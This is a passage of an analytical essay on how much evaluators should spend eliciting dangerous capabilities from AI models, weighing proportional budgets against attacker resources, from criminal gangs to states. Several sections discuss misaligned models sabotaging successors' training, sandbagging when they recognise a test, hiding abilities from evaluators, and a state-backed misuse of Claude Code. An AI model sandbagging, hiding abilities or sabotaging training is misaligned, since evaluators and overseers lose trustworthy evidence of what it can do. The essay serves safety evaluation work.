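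Here the matching rule and a proportional budget give the same result, because the developer is the actor to match. One per cent would then be far too little. If a company is about to give a thousand engineers a model and a large part of its computing power, a test by three people over a fortnight will miss much of what the engineers find in their first month. The developer can get a lot of the missing evidence cheaply by measuring how much more its staff get done with the model than without it.

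Barnes doubted whether AI research should count as a threat model, since faster research is not a harm in itself. She saw it more as a way to judge how soon developers need to act, because a model that greatly accelerates research could quickly make other dangers possible. Even on that view, evaluators need to know what the model can do with the developer's resources.

The same goes for a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, working inside the company. GovAI notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy added a category called high-stakes sabotage, which covers a model with access to sensitive assets that manipulates the training or deployment of its successors. Such a model could use the developer's own resources, so a budget based on an outsider's resources would be the wrong size. In an extreme version that Barnes described to Filan, a model can spend far more on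 drawing out its own abilities than the evaluators spent on testing it. She thinks evaluations stop providing much safety at that point.

These cases are a strong argument for linking the budget in some way to the developer's resources, but a much weaker one when the concern is misuse by outsiders, which is what most dangerous-capability tests are about.

### What one per cent could buy

The best early evidence on whether 1% is a reasonable share appeared three months after Anthropic's policy. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its initial training. To compare techniques tested on very different benchmarks, they converted each improvement into a "compute-equivalent gain".

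The researchers take a model trained with compute C and add the technique, which raises its benchmark score. They then estimate C′, the compute the model would have needed to reach the same score through a bigger training run alone. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the technique raised the score on that benchmark as much as using five times the training compute would have.

Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had one above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used for the initial training, and sometimes less than 0.01%.

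| Technique | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running the model afterwards | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | None | 10 times | Over 9 on many benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning it to use a web browser | About 0.01% | Unchanged | Over 13 on a question-answering test |
| Training a checker to pick the best of 100 answers | About 0.05% | 200 times | Over 26 on a maths test |
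| Fine-tuning it to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | About 0.1% | Unchanged | Over 20 on some tests |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 2.5% | Unchanged | About 10 |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 10% | Unchanged | About 5 in science, over 67 in maths |

On these figures, 1% would have paid for most of the known techniques, with money left over for failed attempts, but it would not have covered the techniques in the last two rows. The gains were also large compared with Anthropic's safety buffer. If training had used up the full fourfold increase allowed between tests, the sixfold buffer would have left room for only a further 1.5-fold gain, and most of the techniques exceeded that on at least one benchmark.

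There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their data from other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that made their methods look good. When they re-estimated the benefit of step-by-step reasoning with newer models, it was smaller. They also suspected that combining techniques brings diminishing returns. The benchmarks mostly covered maths, coding and general knowledge, so the gains on hacking or weapons tasks might be quite different.

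The costs leave out labour, which can be most of the total. One technique in the review trained a checker on human judgements of each step in a solution. Its fine-tuning took about 0.001% of the original training compute, or $500 for a model that cost $50 million, the review's figure for GPT-4. But people also had to label 800,000 steps, which would take about 1,100 hours even at five seconds per label. A rule based on computing costs would leave out this labour.

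The figures also give the cost of applying an existing technique. This is often the relevant cost for attackers, because they can copy published methods. But the figures underestimate the cost for an attacker who has to find a new method, or for an evaluator who wants to anticipate one.

### How post-training outgrew the figure

Developers now spend much more on post-training than they used to, so a budget of 1% of training compute is smaller by comparison. Davidson and colleagues estimated that post-training InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model trained to follow instructions, took about 0.3% as much compute as its initial training. An evaluator with 1% of the training compute would have had about three times as much as OpenAI used for post-training.

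Developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers to large numbers of problems, which has raised spending on post-training relative to initial training. In July 2025 xAI said this stage of Grok 4's training was on the scale of the initial training run. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek put the post-training budget at more than 10% of the initial training cost. Few developers publish such figures, so it is hard to say how much further the shift has gone in 2026.

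If post-training costs 10% as much as the initial run, 1% of the total is about a ninth of the post-training budget, and if the two stages cost the same, it is a fiftieth. So a rule that once let evaluators spend more than the developer had spent on post-training would now limit them to a small fraction of that amount.

Using post-training spending as the base could fix this, but the budget would then depend on how a developer splits its training spending between pre-training and post-training. Ten per cent of post-training spending would have been about 0.03% of the total training cost for InstructGPT, but it would be 5% for a model whose two stages cost the same.

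### The same share at three training costs

The last column compares the original rule's result with the $200,000 that the invented gang from the previous section spends on computing.

| Training cost | Elicitation budget at 1% | Compared with the gang's $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | A quarter |
| $100 million | $1 million | 5 times |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 50 times |

The gang is the same in every row, but the evaluators have less money than it does in the first row and far more in the last.

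The first row matters because cheap models are not always weak. The small model in the table of techniques, which learned from a larger one's explanations, roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT took about ten times as much computing to train. If computing cost the same for both, a 1% rule would give evaluators about a tenth as much money to test the small model as to test ChatGPT, despite their similar abilities.

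Progress in training methods makes the problem worse over time. In a footnote to its 2024 policy, Anthropic used an estimate that better algorithms were worth a 2.8-fold increase in computing power each year. If that rate holds and computing prices stay the same, a model that costs $100 million today could be matched for about $36 million in a year, $13 million in two years and $4.6 million in three. Over those three years, the 1% budget would fall from $1 million to $46,000, even though the capability would be just as dangerous and the gang would still have its $200,000.

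The $10 million budget at the top of the table is far too much if the only attacker is a novice with a chat subscription. But it is not obviously excessive for a state, and a developer that spends $1 billion on training can afford it. Under-testing cheap models is the more serious fault, especially if the developer publishes the weights.

A minimum budget would help. Evaluators could spend 1% of the training cost or $500,000, whichever is larger. But someone has to justify the $500,000, and the natural way to do that is to estimate what attackers can spend, which a proportional budget was supposed to make unnecessary.

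### Who decides what counts as training cost

A developer could also shrink the budget by counting only some of its spending. For example, it might spend $60 million on the initial training run, $20 million on post-training, $120 million on experiments and failed runs, and $100 million on staff and data. One per cent could then mean $200,000 if only post-training counts, $800,000 if both training stages count, or $3 million if everything counts. If the developer later releases an update that cost $3 million to train, it might count only the update and set aside $30,000.

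A small change in wording can change the base used to calculate the budget. Anthropic's 2023 policy refers to 1% of training cost, while its 2024 changelog describes the same rule as 1% of compute. These amounts differ if cost includes salaries and data.

Regulators could settle most of this by defining what counts as the developer's spending. They could count computing operations instead of dollars, which would remove arguments about discounts and salaries, and they could require the count for an updated model to include the operations used for the model it was built on. Auditors could then check the developer's figure against a definite rule. Goemans and colleagues recommend that, whatever standard of elicitation applies, developers document the elicitation process and submit their report, with transcripts of individual runs, to independent review. The independent reviewer could check the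 spending figure at the same time.

The matching rule has a similar weakness, because the developer usually writes the threat model, and a judgement about which attackers to worry about is harder to audit than a training bill. The risk of creative accounting is therefore a reason to define carefully which spending counts, but hardly a reason to prefer the matching rule.

### Attackers' wealth does not depend on the training bill

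A more basic problem with proportional budgets is that a criminal gang does not become richer when a developer spends more on training. A better definition of the base will not solve this.

One reply is that expensive models tend to be more capable, and more capable models attract richer attackers. A state is more likely to try to steal a $1 billion model than a $5 million one. This is probably partly right, but the connection is loose, and it fails for cheap models that have become as capable as expensive ones.

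A better reply starts from the cost of fine-tuning. Davidson and colleagues rely on a standard approximation, in which training a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on D tokens takes about 6ND computing operations. Fine-tuning the same model on d tokens takes about 6Nd. The ratio of the two is

6Nd / 6ND = d / D.

Model size cancels out, so a budget of 1% covers fine-tuning on 1% as many tokens as the developer used in training. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, so 1% would be 3 billion. Teaching it to use a web browser took at most about 25 million tokens, so evaluators could have repeated that work about 120 times.

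Fine-tuning a model with ten times as many parameters on the same examples costs both evaluators and attackers ten times as much. A proportional budget is useful because it keeps constant the amount of further training that evaluators can try. If they have tried ten times as much training as any published technique needs, they have learned something about the model without having to know who the attackers are.

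But this reply covers only fine-tuning. The developer's spending on training has little to do with the cost of writing a scaffold or hiring a virologist, or with how many months an attacker is prepared to keep trying. The formula also doesn't limit what an attacker will spend. A state that stole a $100 million model could spend $20 million fine-tuning it, twenty times the evaluators' 1%, and the evaluators could not learn that from the developer's accounts.

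## The view that evaluators cannot match well-funded attackers

A state that has stolen a model may be able to outspend the model's evaluators however they set their budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) compared evaluators with attackers in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, a paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. They thought evaluators could probably outdo attackers who lack money and expertise, but might not match a state with plenty of both. If they are right, evaluators' failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that a state could not elicit it.

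Barnett and Thiergart argued that evaluators have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous uses for a model before they can conclude that it adds no risk of misuse. Both accepted that this was possible in principle, but thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important routes to harm or under-elicit the model.

They also argued that evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have got the best out of a model. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the memory flaws of one common type. Researchers at Google then gave the same model a better scaffold, called Project Naptime, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. A first test can therefore badly underestimate a model. But these researchers worked at a company, not an intelligence service, so ordinary evaluators could have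 found the missing capability too.

According to this objection, states and other attackers have more money than evaluators, know things evaluators don't, can work for years, search in large numbers, and benefit from techniques invented after the model came out. Evaluators can answer some of these claims better than others.

### More money

The usual reply to the claim that attackers can outspend evaluators is that returns diminish, so a state's larger budget may hardly raise the score. Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to keep improving prompts, fine-tuning and scaffolds until no easily fixed failures remain and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, they add, evaluators should also know of no approach that would predictably bring a large gain.

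Diminishing returns can still leave a rich attacker far ahead. In the invented example from the first section, each doubling of the tokens added 5 percentage points to the success rate. An attacker with budget b′ would therefore beat an evaluator with budget b by

5 × log₂(b′/b) percentage points,

until the success rate approached 100%. An attacker with 1,000 times the evaluator's tokens has about ten more doublings, which are worth 50 points. If the evaluators double their own budget, they close only 5 points of the gap.

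How soon the gains run out depends on the task. On HealthBench, a medical test, AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget. On simulated network attacks, AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau up to 100 million tokens. AISI suspects that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit to see if it works. The argument from diminishing returns is therefore weakest for hacking, and newer models have weakened it further. Older models levelled off early on cyber tasks, but AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

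Evaluators can make up for some of the missing money with better methods. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows how much by comparing two hypotheses, that a model is dangerous and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one round of testing produces the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. After n independent rounds without a harmful result, the odds that the model is dangerous change by a factor of

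[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

The table applies this formula to illustrative rates from Kaur, for an evaluator who initially gives the model a 50% chance of being dangerous.

| Method | q₁ | q₀ | Rounds without harm | Chance that the model is dangerous afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 44% |
| Skilled campaign that separates the two cases well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 10% |
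| Skilled campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 12% |
| Campaign that succeeds equally often in both cases | 90% | 90% | Any number | 50% |

One failed campaign like the one in the second row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts from the fixed list. So a small, skilled team can learn more than a large, less skilled one, as long as it knows roughly how often its method works on dangerous models.

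Evaluators can estimate how well their elicitation method works by practising on a model that they know has the capability. METR has suggested using a "password-locked" model, which developers train to act less capable than it is unless the prompt contains a password. If evaluators usually recover the hidden ability without the password, they have some reason to trust their method. They have no such practice model for a capability that only a state's secret methods can bring out.

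### Secret knowledge

Goemans and colleagues give the example of a state with a private database of software vulnerabilities. Better training examples can make a model better at hacking, so the state might get much more out of fine-tuning than evaluators who have only public examples. Attackers who find a good new scaffold also have reasons to hide it, so evaluators who follow public leaderboards and code-sharing sites will see only part of the progress.

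A larger budget would not let evaluators match a rival state, because they cannot buy its secrets. Barnett and Thiergart add that outsiders cannot reliably estimate what the most capable states can do, because governments classify that information. Evaluators may therefore not know whether they need twice as much effort or a hundred times as much.

Government evaluators could match well-funded attackers more closely than private ones can. Goemans and colleagues recommend that developers work with national cybersecurity authorities, which know of attack methods they cannot publish. But an agency would presumably hesitate to use the best undisclosed flaws it knows of in a test if that risked exposing them, and it knows less about its rivals' secret methods than about its own. Evaluators also have to be careful about sharing methods with one another. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety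 Research Priorities* warns that methods for bringing out more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

However, evaluators have some advantages that attackers lack. They can test a helpful-only model, fine-tune it, and ask the people who built it for advice. They can also work openly, whereas an attacker without the weights, even a rich state, has to use the developer's service and get past its safeguards without losing the account.

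These advantages last only while the weights are secure. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited experts who believed that determined states could already steal the weights of leading models. Anthropic was no more optimistic in February 2026, quoting a report by the research organisation RAND in which the highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, is "currently not possible". The evaluators' special access is therefore a less dependable advantage against states than against amateurs, whom evaluators would probably outdo without it.

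### More time, and techniques that come later

A state with a stolen model can keep working on it for years, while evaluators often have only weeks. The state can also use techniques invented after the test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that such a technique may show that a released model's safeguards were too weak all along.

A developer can also make the evaluators' results out of date by continuing to train the model. In 2026, AISI tested a newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

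*When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an analysis from the nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes re-testing models regularly, much as Anthropic's earlier policies required. Developers would divide a model's deployment into periods short enough that elicitation methods change little, and test the model again in each one.

This works only while the developer can still restrict the model or add safeguards. For an open-weight model, the first test matters most, even though evaluators have to do it with the oldest techniques.

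Spending a few years on one model may help attackers less than it seems. If a team works on a stolen 2026 model until 2029, the models anyone can download by then may do the same tasks with no extra work. The team still gains something if newer models don't offer the capability, or if developers guard those models better.

Some of what a state did in those years might also go beyond elicitation. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes that post-training elicits a capability if it makes already reachable behaviour more reliable, and creates one if it extends what the model can reach. Victims would suffer the same harm in both cases, but evaluators are hardly at fault for missing a capability that an attacker later built.

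The cost of building a comparable model from scratch also sets a rough limit on the attacker budgets that evaluators need to consider. A state gains little from stealing a model if making it dangerous would cost as much as building its own. This limit is very high, perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, so it rules out only the most extreme budgets.

### Many attackers at once

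The number of teams of attackers can matter as much as how much each team spends. Suppose each independent team has a 1% chance of finding a technique that makes a model dangerous. One team will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 300 teams succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If that team publishes its method, everyone else can use it too.

Different teams do get very different results from the same model. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, cite a comparison on 89 command-line tasks. The same model's success rate ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on which publicly ranked scaffold it used. An evaluator with a mediocre scaffold could have missed most of what the model can do. In this case, switching to a better scaffold would have cost little, because the best ones were on a public ranking.

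No red team can match everyone who works on AI, but *When does capability elicitation bound risk* argues that it may not need to. A lone terrorist benefits from AI researchers' work mostly by reading what they publish, and evaluators can read the same papers, so they only have to keep up with the terrorist. This is a good answer when the technique is public and the developer still controls the model. It doesn't work if the technique stays secret, and with an open-weight model, evaluators may learn about a technique only after the weights are released and can't be recalled.

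Large numbers of attackers will also come across rare successes that a test would miss. If a model gives dangerous help once in 100,000 attempts, evaluators who try 10,000 times have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing. Attackers who together make a million attempts can expect around ten successes. By Kaur's formula, evaluators would need about 139,000 attempts without a success to halve the odds that the model has this success rate rather than one half as high. At some point, running more prompts becomes impractical, and evaluators need a more sensitive method or a different kind of evidence.

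Attackers still have to recognise these rare successes. This is often easy in hacking, but much harder for a novice with 100,000 sets of laboratory instructions, only one of which is right.

### Whether a state needs the model

A state that already employs excellent hackers or weapons scientists might not spend years on an AI model. Barnett and Thiergart accept this for models that don't greatly exceed human ability, since a sophisticated attacker might find it easier to pursue its goals directly. They make an exception for models that offer something new or save enough money to justify the work. Even a model worse than a human expert could qualify if it let a state automate attacks on an unprecedented scale.

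That exception now looks important in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that a group manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, into trying to break into about thirty targets around the world. Anthropic has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers had the model carry out the intrusions as well as give advice. So a state-backed group found a commercial model worth using well before OpenAI rated Astra as Critical.

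The group misused a product that anyone could buy, which is much cheaper than stealing a model and fine-tuning it for a year, so the case doesn't show that the group spent heavily on elicitation. It is good evidence that states want these models' capabilities, but weaker evidence that they will outspend evaluators to get them.

The distinction between amateur and state attackers has also become less clear. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, covered operations that Anthropic had disrupted, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and exploit development by a group of Chinese undergraduates. Townsend (2026), in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, reported that criminals as well as states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale their attacks.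 A threat model that sorts attackers by their unaided skill is therefore out of date. Evaluators who are confident they can outdo amateurs should assume that those amateurs have AI assistance, although evaluators can use the same assistance themselves.

### Problems that more money would not solve

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* separates two questions that evaluators often treat as one: what a human attacker could get a model to do, and what the model might do by itself once it is in use. Evaluators who fall short on the first question can hire more people, but they can get the second wrong whatever their budget.

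One reason is that people may not know the best way for a model to do a task. Evaluators often fine-tune a model on human demonstrations, which teaches it to work as a person would. But AI agents sometimes do better with methods that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. If a model performs best with a strange strategy, training it on human demonstrations could make it worse.

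Evaluators can instead reward the model for good results, but then they have to recognise good results. Money helps up to a point, since it can pay for a person to spend a week checking what the model produced in five minutes. It stops helping once the model's work is so far beyond human ability that no reviewer can tell excellent work from mediocre work.

A shortage of suitable tasks also makes elicitation harder. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five and test it on the other five. If the model deliberately underperforms only on a task that involves colluding with other AI systems, and that task is in the test set, training on the first five may not remove the behaviour. Models might also acquire some skills only during a month-long task, and developers may not know how to train those skills directly.

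*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues more generally that a model can hide its abilities if it can detect every distinction that its evaluator can. Such a model can behave exactly like a weaker one, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart from behaviour alone. Trying harder to elicit the hidden abilities does not help, though a more perceptive evaluator might. A developer who argues from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability is therefore assuming that the model cooperated.

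These problems are weaker evidence than they might seem that evaluators cannot match states, because a state's engineers would also struggle to demonstrate superhuman hacking or recognise it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators concerned with misuse need to consider only what people can elicit from a model. A spy agency could not use an ability that nobody can elicit, but a misaligned model might be able to.

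The exception is a model that deliberately performs badly when it recognises a test but works normally for paying customers. An attacker with a cheap subscription could get more from such a model than evaluators who spent millions of dollars, so matching the attacker's budget would not help.

### Adding a safety margin

Evaluators who cannot match an attacker can still add a safety margin for capabilities the attacker might elicit. METR's guidelines from March 2024 explain how to do this without doing all of the attacker's work. Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning and good tools, and practise on a development set of tasks. They then run the model on a separate test set and examine each failure.

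If a failure looks easy to fix, evaluators fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the model continue, or count the attempt as a success. Typical cases are a model refusing on ethical grounds or submitting an answer without checking it when it has plenty of tokens left. If the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea, and evaluators have made a good-faith effort to improve the model's performance on the development set, the failure still counts. Some fixes help with one kind of task but hurt with another. For example, telling a model to check every step might use up its tokens. Evaluators can either patch these failures during the test or look for a reasonable compromise beforehand.

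At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically, that they don't think another team is likely to do much better, and that their safety margin is large enough. METR would ideally have a second team check these claims by trying to beat the score.

The declaration covers only known methods. METR acknowledged that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might bring a large gain within a week, and it did not ask evaluators to rule this out. The guidelines therefore deal well with carelessness by evaluators but rely on the safety margin to cover what many attackers might find. METR also described the guidelines as informed guesses, since it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

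To roughly estimate how large the margin should be, METR tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks in programming, research, cybersecurity and general reasoning. With a simple scaffold, the original model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks, and the version OpenAI had post-trained succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the prompts and tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

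Like Barnes's account of GPT-4, the result suggested that outsiders will not easily make a model far more capable once its developer has done competent post-training. METR was cautious about this conclusion because it had lacked access to the weights, had left out several obvious techniques, and had used mostly non-dangerous tasks, on which OpenAI had probably already made the easy improvements. It expected that considerable improvement was still possible.

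Later results have justified the caution. METR's agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but AISI has since found models that were still solving additional cyber tasks at 50 million. The range from 20% to 80% across scaffolds is also far wider than METR's 8-point gain. An 8-point margin might have been reasonable for GPT-4, but it would probably be much too small for a cyber test in 2026. AISI is working on ways to use runs with small token budgets to forecast results at larger ones. That could produce a margin for each model and task, at least for token use.

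Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about how testing affects the margin. They place danger on a single scale and take the most dangerous behaviour that a set of tests detects as the estimate. In the simplest version, the tests are equally sensitive at every level, with sensitivity k. The chance that the model's true level is at least g above the estimate is then

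e^(−kg).

The average gap is 1/k, and a margin of about 3/k would cover the gap 95% of the time. If evaluators double the sensitivity of their tests, they can halve the margin, but no amount of testing brings it to zero. The gap grows if models reach levels of danger for which evaluators have few good tests, so a margin that worked for one generation of models can fail for the next. Nobody knows k precisely, and Bova and colleagues expect it to be hard to measure.

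Secret techniques are the hardest to allow for because evaluators have no data on them. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting thresholds low enough that an unexpected improvement would not immediately make the model dangerous. This applies a margin to the threshold instead of the score, and someone still has to choose how large the margin should be.

### Acting as though the capability were present

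A developer can also protect a model as if it were dangerous instead of trying to prove that it is safe. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model needed them. Anthropic had earlier concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need them, but Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic decided that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

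The main protections were software filters, which monitored prompts and answers in real time to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. These controls included limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, which make the weights hard to steal unnoticed because the files are so large. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

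This approach changes what happens when the evidence is unclear. Weak elicitation benefits developers if they need proof of danger before they act, but if they need proof of safety before they relax precautions, it leaves them with costly safeguards and a reason to test more thoroughly. Developers can then act sensibly even if evaluators cannot match a state's resources.

The evidence has since become even less clear. In February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had applied the safeguards as a precaution, but found that its uncertainty was a weak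 argument for getting other companies and governments to act.

The approach has a more serious weakness against states. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 protections to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. If a developer cannot rule out that a state could make a model dangerous, it ought to apply protections that would stop a state. Anthropic expected those to be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve. The developer then has to keep the model from its customers, get help from a government, or accept the risk. Even an unreleased model is exposed if a state can steal its weights.

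A developer also needs some limit on what it presumes. Nobody can rule out that an intelligence service with unlimited time could make an old chatbot dangerous, but guarding every old chatbot like a weapons laboratory would be absurd. To decide which models are close enough to being dangerous to worry about, developers still need good elicitation and an estimate of how much more capability an attacker could elicit.

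Barnett and Thiergart therefore still see a use for evaluations. If evaluators elicit a dangerous capability, the model has it, regardless of what any state can do. They recommend setting conservative limits in advance and halting development if a test result exceeds one, at least until the developer has a more principled argument for safety. They warn that developers who reach this point will be tempted to find a quick fix, or to argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify stopping.

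## Can an attacker's resources be turned into an evaluation budget?

To plan a test around a "realistic attacker", evaluators first need to express that attacker's resources in tokens, weeks of skilled work and GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour). Several organisations have published attacker profiles that include figures, but converting these into an evaluation budget takes some arithmetic and many assumptions. For a mid-sized criminal group, the resulting estimate is probably right to within a factor of ten. The method works less well for novices, who need little computing, and for states, whose budgets are secret.

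### The published profiles

The most detailed profiles come from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts hacking operations into five tiers of "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the tier definitions to study how AI companies can protect their research ideas.

| Tier | Staff | Time | Money, up to | Examples |
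|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
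| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research | Years | $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

Attackers from OC2 upwards also have infrastructure they already own, and the top two tiers have state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications. OC3 also includes insiders, such as disgruntled senior researchers, who have far less money than a criminal group but much better access.

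RAND describes the tiers as points on a continuum, and the budget rises a hundredfold between OC2 and OC3, and again between OC4 and OC5. An evaluator who rounds a gang with $50,000 up to OC3 assumes it has twenty times its real budget.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "non-state external threats" in nearly the same terms as OC3. Their operations are comparable to those of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million. These attackers have major infrastructure but no existing access to the target. The Code puts insiders in a separate category, which also covers AI models that copy out their own weights.

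In October 2024, Anthropic published a different kind of attacker profile, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These attackers have a basic science or engineering background, up to a year and an unspecified amount of funding, but no specialised expertise at the start. Anthropic's threshold depends on how much more they could achieve with full access to the model than with the online resources available in 2023. Anthropic admits that this comparison is hard to make in practice.

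A commentary published at the time, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, suggested that this threshold might leave out moderately sophisticated non-state groups, such as a terrorist organisation with one trained microbiologist. Anthropic's July 2026 policy describes a well-funded team, but only for novel weapons, where the concern is that a model could replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A partly trained group that wants to make a known agent therefore still has no profile of its own.

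### Figures borrowed from another problem

The attacker profiles from RAND and the EU Code are meant to help developers stop people from stealing model weights, not to estimate how hard a thief would work on the model afterwards. The ten professionals in OC3 know how to break into networks, so they could probably judge whether a model's hacking advice is any good, but they may never have fine-tuned a model. The million dollars also pays for the break-in, so a group that spent it all on stealing the weights would need more money for elicitation. If the model is open-weight, the group can spend the whole sum on elicitation because it doesn't need to steal the weights.

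A team led by SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, applied the tiers to misuse in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025). The paper presents nine models of cyberattacks, from invoice fraud by OC1 amateurs to espionage by an OC5 state unit. Each model combines the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one launches per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does.

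Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either because they have got past its safeguards or because they use a modified open-weight model. This is a reasonable shortcut for estimating harm, but it means the researchers don't estimate the attacker's elicitation budget, so evaluators have to estimate it themselves.

### Converting a million euros

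The conversion starts with what the attacker wants, because that limits what is worth spending. Murray and colleagues model two ransomware gangs at the OC3 tier, each with about $1 million. One seeks an average ransom of about $100,000 from small and medium-sized firms, and the other seeks about $1 million from large ones. No sensible gang would spend $1 million to collect $100,000 once. If a gang attacks K victims, a share q of them pay, and the average ransom is V, then its budget b is only worth spending if

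b < K × q × V.

If 10% of victims pay $100,000 each, the gang needs more than 100 victims to recover $1 million. It therefore has to spread its budget over a whole campaign, and spends only a small part of the money for running the model on each victim.

The next step is to establish what access the group has to the model. A group with the weights can rent chips and use the model however it likes, while a group without them has to buy tokens from the developer. The table shows the remaining steps for the EU Code's ten-person group, assuming it uses an open-weight model. The euro limit, the ten people and the "several months" come from the Code, and everything else is an illustrative assumption.

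| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | The group spends the full EUR 1 million, and a euro equals a dollar | $1 million |
| Money for computing | One fifth of the total | $200,000 |
| Chip time | An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, rents for $4.50 an hour | 44,000 GPU-hours |
| Adapting and running the model | Half the hours for each | 22,000 GPU-hours each |
| Fine-tuning | The model has 100 billion parameters, and a chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second | 53 billion training tokens |
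| Running | A chip handles 1,000 tokens a second | 80 billion tokens |
| Attempts | Each takes 50 million tokens | 1,600 attempts |
| Labour | Ten people work for six months and spend a third of their time on the model | 87 staff-weeks |

The 44,000 hours would run 64 chips for about a month, long enough to train on 53 billion tokens. That is plenty for fine-tuning, at about 2,000 times what it took to teach GPT-3 to use a web browser. The group is much more likely to run out of labour than compute. If one specialist wrote 20 good training examples each working day for all 87 weeks, the group would have 8,700 examples. At 5,000 tokens each, that is about 44 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what it could train on. The group could get around this by having another model write the examples, or by rewarding the model automatically when an exploit works.

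An evaluator who wants to match this group therefore needs the 87 staff-weeks as well as the chips. Fifteen people could do that much work in about six weeks if it can be split evenly among them.

The chip price is the easiest assumption to replace, because evaluators can look up the current rate. The share of money spent on computing is much harder to estimate. RAND doesn't specify whether the budget in its definitions includes wages. This matters a great deal at OC4, because $10 million spread over 100 people for a year is only $100,000 each. Criminals who work for a share of the ransom have no wage bill, so they could spend most of their money on chips.

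The group would get about 8,000 GPU-hours if the share were 5% and the price $6, but 250,000 if the share were 50% and the price $2. In the earlier invented example, where each doubling of tokens added 5 percentage points to the success rate, this thirtyfold range would move the rate by about 25 points. This is another reason for evaluators to record scores at several budgets.

Without the weights, the group has no use for GPU-hours. At an assumed $5 per million tokens, its $200,000 would buy 40 billion tokens from the developer, enough for 800 attempts. Getting past the safeguards would take some of its staff-weeks.

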